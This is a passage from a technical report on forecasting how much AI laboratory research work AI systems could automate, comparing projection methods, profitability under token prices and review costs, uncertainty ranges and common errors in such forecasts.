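Such differences are hard to see in the technical share. In the fast case, 98% and 99.8% look nearly the same, but in a laboratory with 2,000 researchers, the first leaves work for 33 of them and the second for 4. By Amdahl's law, staff work would go 61 times faster with the first share and about 560 times faster with the second (own arithmetic). A forecast should therefore always include the human-only share too.

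Most of the twelvefold difference comes from how fast the human-only share falls as compute grows. The share falls in proportion to C^(−0.35) near the top of the S-curve, and in proportion to C^(−0.59) under the task-length method. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the difference in exponents accounts for a factor of 5.4. The remaining factor of 2.3 arises because the same increase in compute removes a smaller fraction of the human-only work in the middle of the S-curve than near the top, whereas under the task-length method it removes the same fraction at every stage (own arithmetic).

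There is little evidence for either exponent. Lowering Tadepalli's threshold for long tasks from four hours to two adds only four tasks to his sample, but it raises the share of work that the task-length method leaves to people from 1.0% to 6.3%, which is about half the share the S-curve leaves (own arithmetic).

The starting share also affects the S-curve projection more than the task-length projection. Raising it from 25% to 50% lowers the human-only share from 21% to 8% in the S-curve projection, but only from 1.2% to 0.8% in the task-length projection (own arithmetic).

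The results with improved algorithms are much less certain. Whitfill and colleagues give a 95% interval for algorithmic progress of 1.9-fold to 37-fold a year. Over 4.6 years, that compounds to between 21-fold and 16 million-fold (own arithmetic).

### Applying the profit test

Suppose the laboratory keeps using its 10^27 FLOP model for the work it can already do, and 95% of this work passes the profit test. That contributes 36 percentage points to the profitable share. On the central S-curve with 2026 algorithms, the larger model can do another 50 percentage points of the work. How much of this additional work is profitable depends on token prices, the model's reliability and the cost of review.

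The following assumptions about the new work are invented, except for the token price:

- Each task costs $2,400 when a person does it.
- A task takes between 1 million and 100 million tokens, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.
- The larger model costs $345 per million tokens, the earlier estimate for a balanced model on present chips.
- The model succeeds 90% of the time, and each review costs $300.
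- The reviewer misses a fifth of the bad attempts, and each missed error costs $20,000. For a fifth of the work, it costs $100,000.

At this token price, 42% of the new work would be profitable if the model never failed and nobody reviewed its output. Review and the 10% failure rate lower this to 37%, and missed errors at $20,000 each lower it to 32%. Automating work where a missed error costs $100,000 loses money even with free inference, and excluding that work leaves 26% of the new work profitable. The profitable share is then 48%, compared with a technical share of 87% (own arithmetic).

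The next table shows the profitable share at lower token prices. The technical share is 87% in the S-curve column and 99% in the task-length column (own arithmetic).

| What does the new work | Cost per million tokens | Profitable share, S-curve | Profitable share, task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 10^30 FLOP model on present chips | $345 | 48% | 51% |
| The same model on chips four years on | $70 | 62% | 68% |
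| A small distilled model that matches it, on present chips | $11 | 75% | 85% |

At the highest price, the choice of projection method has little effect on how much work people would keep: 52% under one method and 49% under the other. The methods' estimates of the work AI can't do differ by a factor of 12, but AI could do most of the work people would keep, only at a loss. Data on token use and success rates for a few dozen hard tasks would improve a forecast of profitable automation more than a better estimate of k would.

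Most of the gap would close if a small model could learn to match the large one. Training a smaller model on more data helps less than its low running cost suggests. Tadepalli cites an estimate that a tenfold saving in inference takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. A 10^30 FLOP run that achieved this saving would produce a model only as capable as one from a balanced run of 10^28 to 10^29 FLOP. At $35 per million tokens, that model could profitably automate between 49% and 60% of tasks on the S-curve (own arithmetic).

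Even with the distilled model, the profitable share on the S-curve stays 12 percentage points below the technical share. Tasks with very expensive errors account for about 10 of those points, and only a more reliable model or better review would make them profitable.

If algorithms also improve, price may no longer limit which tasks are profitable to automate. If inference efficiency improves as much as training efficiency, as METR assumes, a 320-fold gain would lower the price from $345 to about $1. The profitable share would then be 84% on the S-curve and 86% by task length, and most of the remaining tasks would be unprofitable because errors on them are expensive (own arithmetic).

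### From single values to a range

To get a range, the forecaster replaces the single value of each input with a distribution. For the task-length method with 2026 algorithms, one reasonable choice is:

- a starting share anywhere from 25% to 50%, with all values equally likely
- an e (the response of the horizon to training compute) anywhere from 0.227 to 0.454, with all values equally likely
- a k between 0.52 and 1.87, with equal chances for equal ratios, as in Tadepalli's simulation

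The usual next step is a simulation. A computer draws a value for each input, calculates the result, and repeats this many thousands of times. Three inputs are few enough to calculate the distribution of the technical share directly (own arithmetic):

| | Technical share | Human-only share |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs at their slowest | 67% | 33% |
| Slower than this in one case in ten | 83% | 17% |
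| Median | 94% | 6% |
| Faster than this in one case in ten | 99% | 1% |
| All inputs at their fastest | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The first and last rows exaggerate the range, since all three inputs are rarely at the same extreme at once.

The median human-only share of 6% is about six times the central result of 1.0%, because the central values of k and e lie towards the fast end of their ranges. Similarly, the central inputs in Tadepalli's simulation give capability returns of 3.45, but the median across his draws is 2.01. A forecaster who quotes a central case beside a simulated range should check that the case is near the middle of that range.

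Some inputs have to vary together. Whitfill and colleagues attribute to algorithms whatever growth in the horizon larger training runs don't explain, so a lower e implies faster algorithmic progress. Algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year if e is 0.454, but they must improve about 56-fold a year to explain the same trend if e is 0.227. With either pair, the horizon lengthens about 320-fold in 4.6 years. Drawing the two inputs separately could pair the low values, which gives 18-fold, or the high values, which gives 100,000-fold (own arithmetic), and neither pair fits the trend used to estimate the inputs.

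*GATE* avoids a similar problem through its definitions. It puts the compute needed for full automation between 10^33 and 10^41 FLOP, and the point where automation begins to rise moves with the value chosen. If a forecaster sampled the gap between that point and full automation separately, the rise could begin below the size of existing models.

Sharing an input doesn't always do much to change the probability that two conditions both hold. Growth in research staff affects both of Tadepalli's conditions for an intelligence explosion, but both hold in 49% of his draws, compared with the 48% expected if they were independent (own arithmetic).

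### Which inputs matter most

A Sobol index measures how much each input contributes to the uncertainty. For an input xᵢ and a result Y, it is

Sᵢ = 1 − E(Var[Y | xᵢ])/Var(Y)

This is the expected fraction of the variance in Y that learning xᵢ exactly would remove. In the three-input example, where Y is the logarithm of the human-only share, k accounts for 75% of the variance, e for 21% and the starting share for 1%. The remaining 3% comes from the interaction between k and e (own arithmetic).

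In Tadepalli's simulation, by contrast, k accounts for only 2%. He asks whether an explosion occurs, and his capability condition usually holds by a wide margin whatever the value of k. His result depends mostly on efficiency progress, which doesn't enter the task-length projection even though both forecasts use the same data.

METR uses a simpler method. It fixes one parameter at a time, draws the others from their ranges, and plots the median date of 99% automation. The plot shows which way each parameter moves the date, but it can miss effects that appear only when two parameters change together.

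### Doubt about the model itself

None of these calculations allows for the possibility that the formula is wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reaches a different conclusion from Tadepalli about whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration. It estimates that, for that to happen, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Reported speed-ups suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, which is below the threshold. Tadepalli's central estimates put progress slightly above his own threshold. The paper acknowledges that its model may be misspecified and that the 9% seems to be rising.

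The 15% threshold comes from a model in which better AI helps only by doing more research per unit of inference compute. *TasteVal* (2026) compares how well AI systems and human experts choose experiments. If AI also chooses better experiments, each unit of experiment compute yields more progress too, which the model leaves out. Adding this effect to the model is better than widening the ranges of the existing inputs to account for it.

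It is best to report each model's results separately before combining them. Averaging the two central human-only shares, 13% and 1.0%, gives 7.0%, while averaging their logarithms gives 3.6% (own arithmetic). There is no neutral way to choose between these averages, and both hide the models' disagreement. The models may also share a mistake. Both assume that if AI can do a task at one level of compute, it can do that task at every higher level, and neither includes the cost of a task.

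### Errors that carry over between steps

Some errors are hard to find because each step looks right on its own. The most serious is probably counting algorithmic progress twice. METR's time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, while training compute has grown about 4.5-fold a year. Attributing all of the horizon's growth to compute implies that it rises by 1.28% for every 1% of extra compute, instead of 0.454%. The 1.28% already includes the effect of better algorithms, so adding a 3.5-fold yearly gain from algorithms counts it twice. Applying the formula to past growth reveals the mistake, because it gives a doubling time of about 72 days instead of 131 (own arithmetic).

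A forecast can change several-fold if its steps weight tasks differently. Tadepalli's k of 1.31 weights each task by its length, to match a share of hours. Weighting the same 15 tasks equally gives a k of 1.74, which would lower the projected human-only share from 1.0% to 0.3% if combined with a starting share in hours (own arithmetic). For the same reason, such a formula shouldn't use an unweighted average of Epoch AI's ratings for its sixty-odd tasks. A forecaster can check for this error by splitting a long task into several short ones on paper, keeping total hours and pay the same. If the forecast changes, some step depends on the number of tasks.

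Use of AI agents does not by itself show that they are profitable. Forecasters can confuse the two because laboratories publish more about use. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. That share could have grown from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%, and neither would show that agents did the work more cheaply than people. A forecast that treats use as profit usually contains token counts or numbers of agents, but no success rates, review times or staff costs.

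A benchmark success rate can also greatly overstate success on real work. Under the constant-failure rule, a model with a 16-hour horizon on METR's suite succeeds on 71% of eight-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents, working alone, succeeded on 35% of real research tasks of four to eight hours in October. In the eight-hour example from the profit test, a 71% success rate saves about $1,200 per task and a 35% rate saves $340 (own arithmetic). A forecaster can detect the error by calculating today's share from the benchmark and comparing it with what AI is doing at a laboratory.

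Using only a benchmark's rate of improvement is safer but still requires an assumption. *TasteVal* assumes that the benefit of better taste grows as fast in frontier research as in its tests. Those tests run on a single H100 with quick, reliable scoring, while frontier experiments are far larger and run in parallel.

Fitting a curve to a few months of one laboratory's data can produce absurd results. At the 1/v of 0.36 implied by Anthropic's index, a thousandfold increase in compute from a share of 37.5% would leave a staff of 2,000 with less than two minutes of work a year in total (own arithmetic). Repeating the fit with a different standard for automated work, such as AL3 instead of AL4, would show whether the steep slope depends on that choice.
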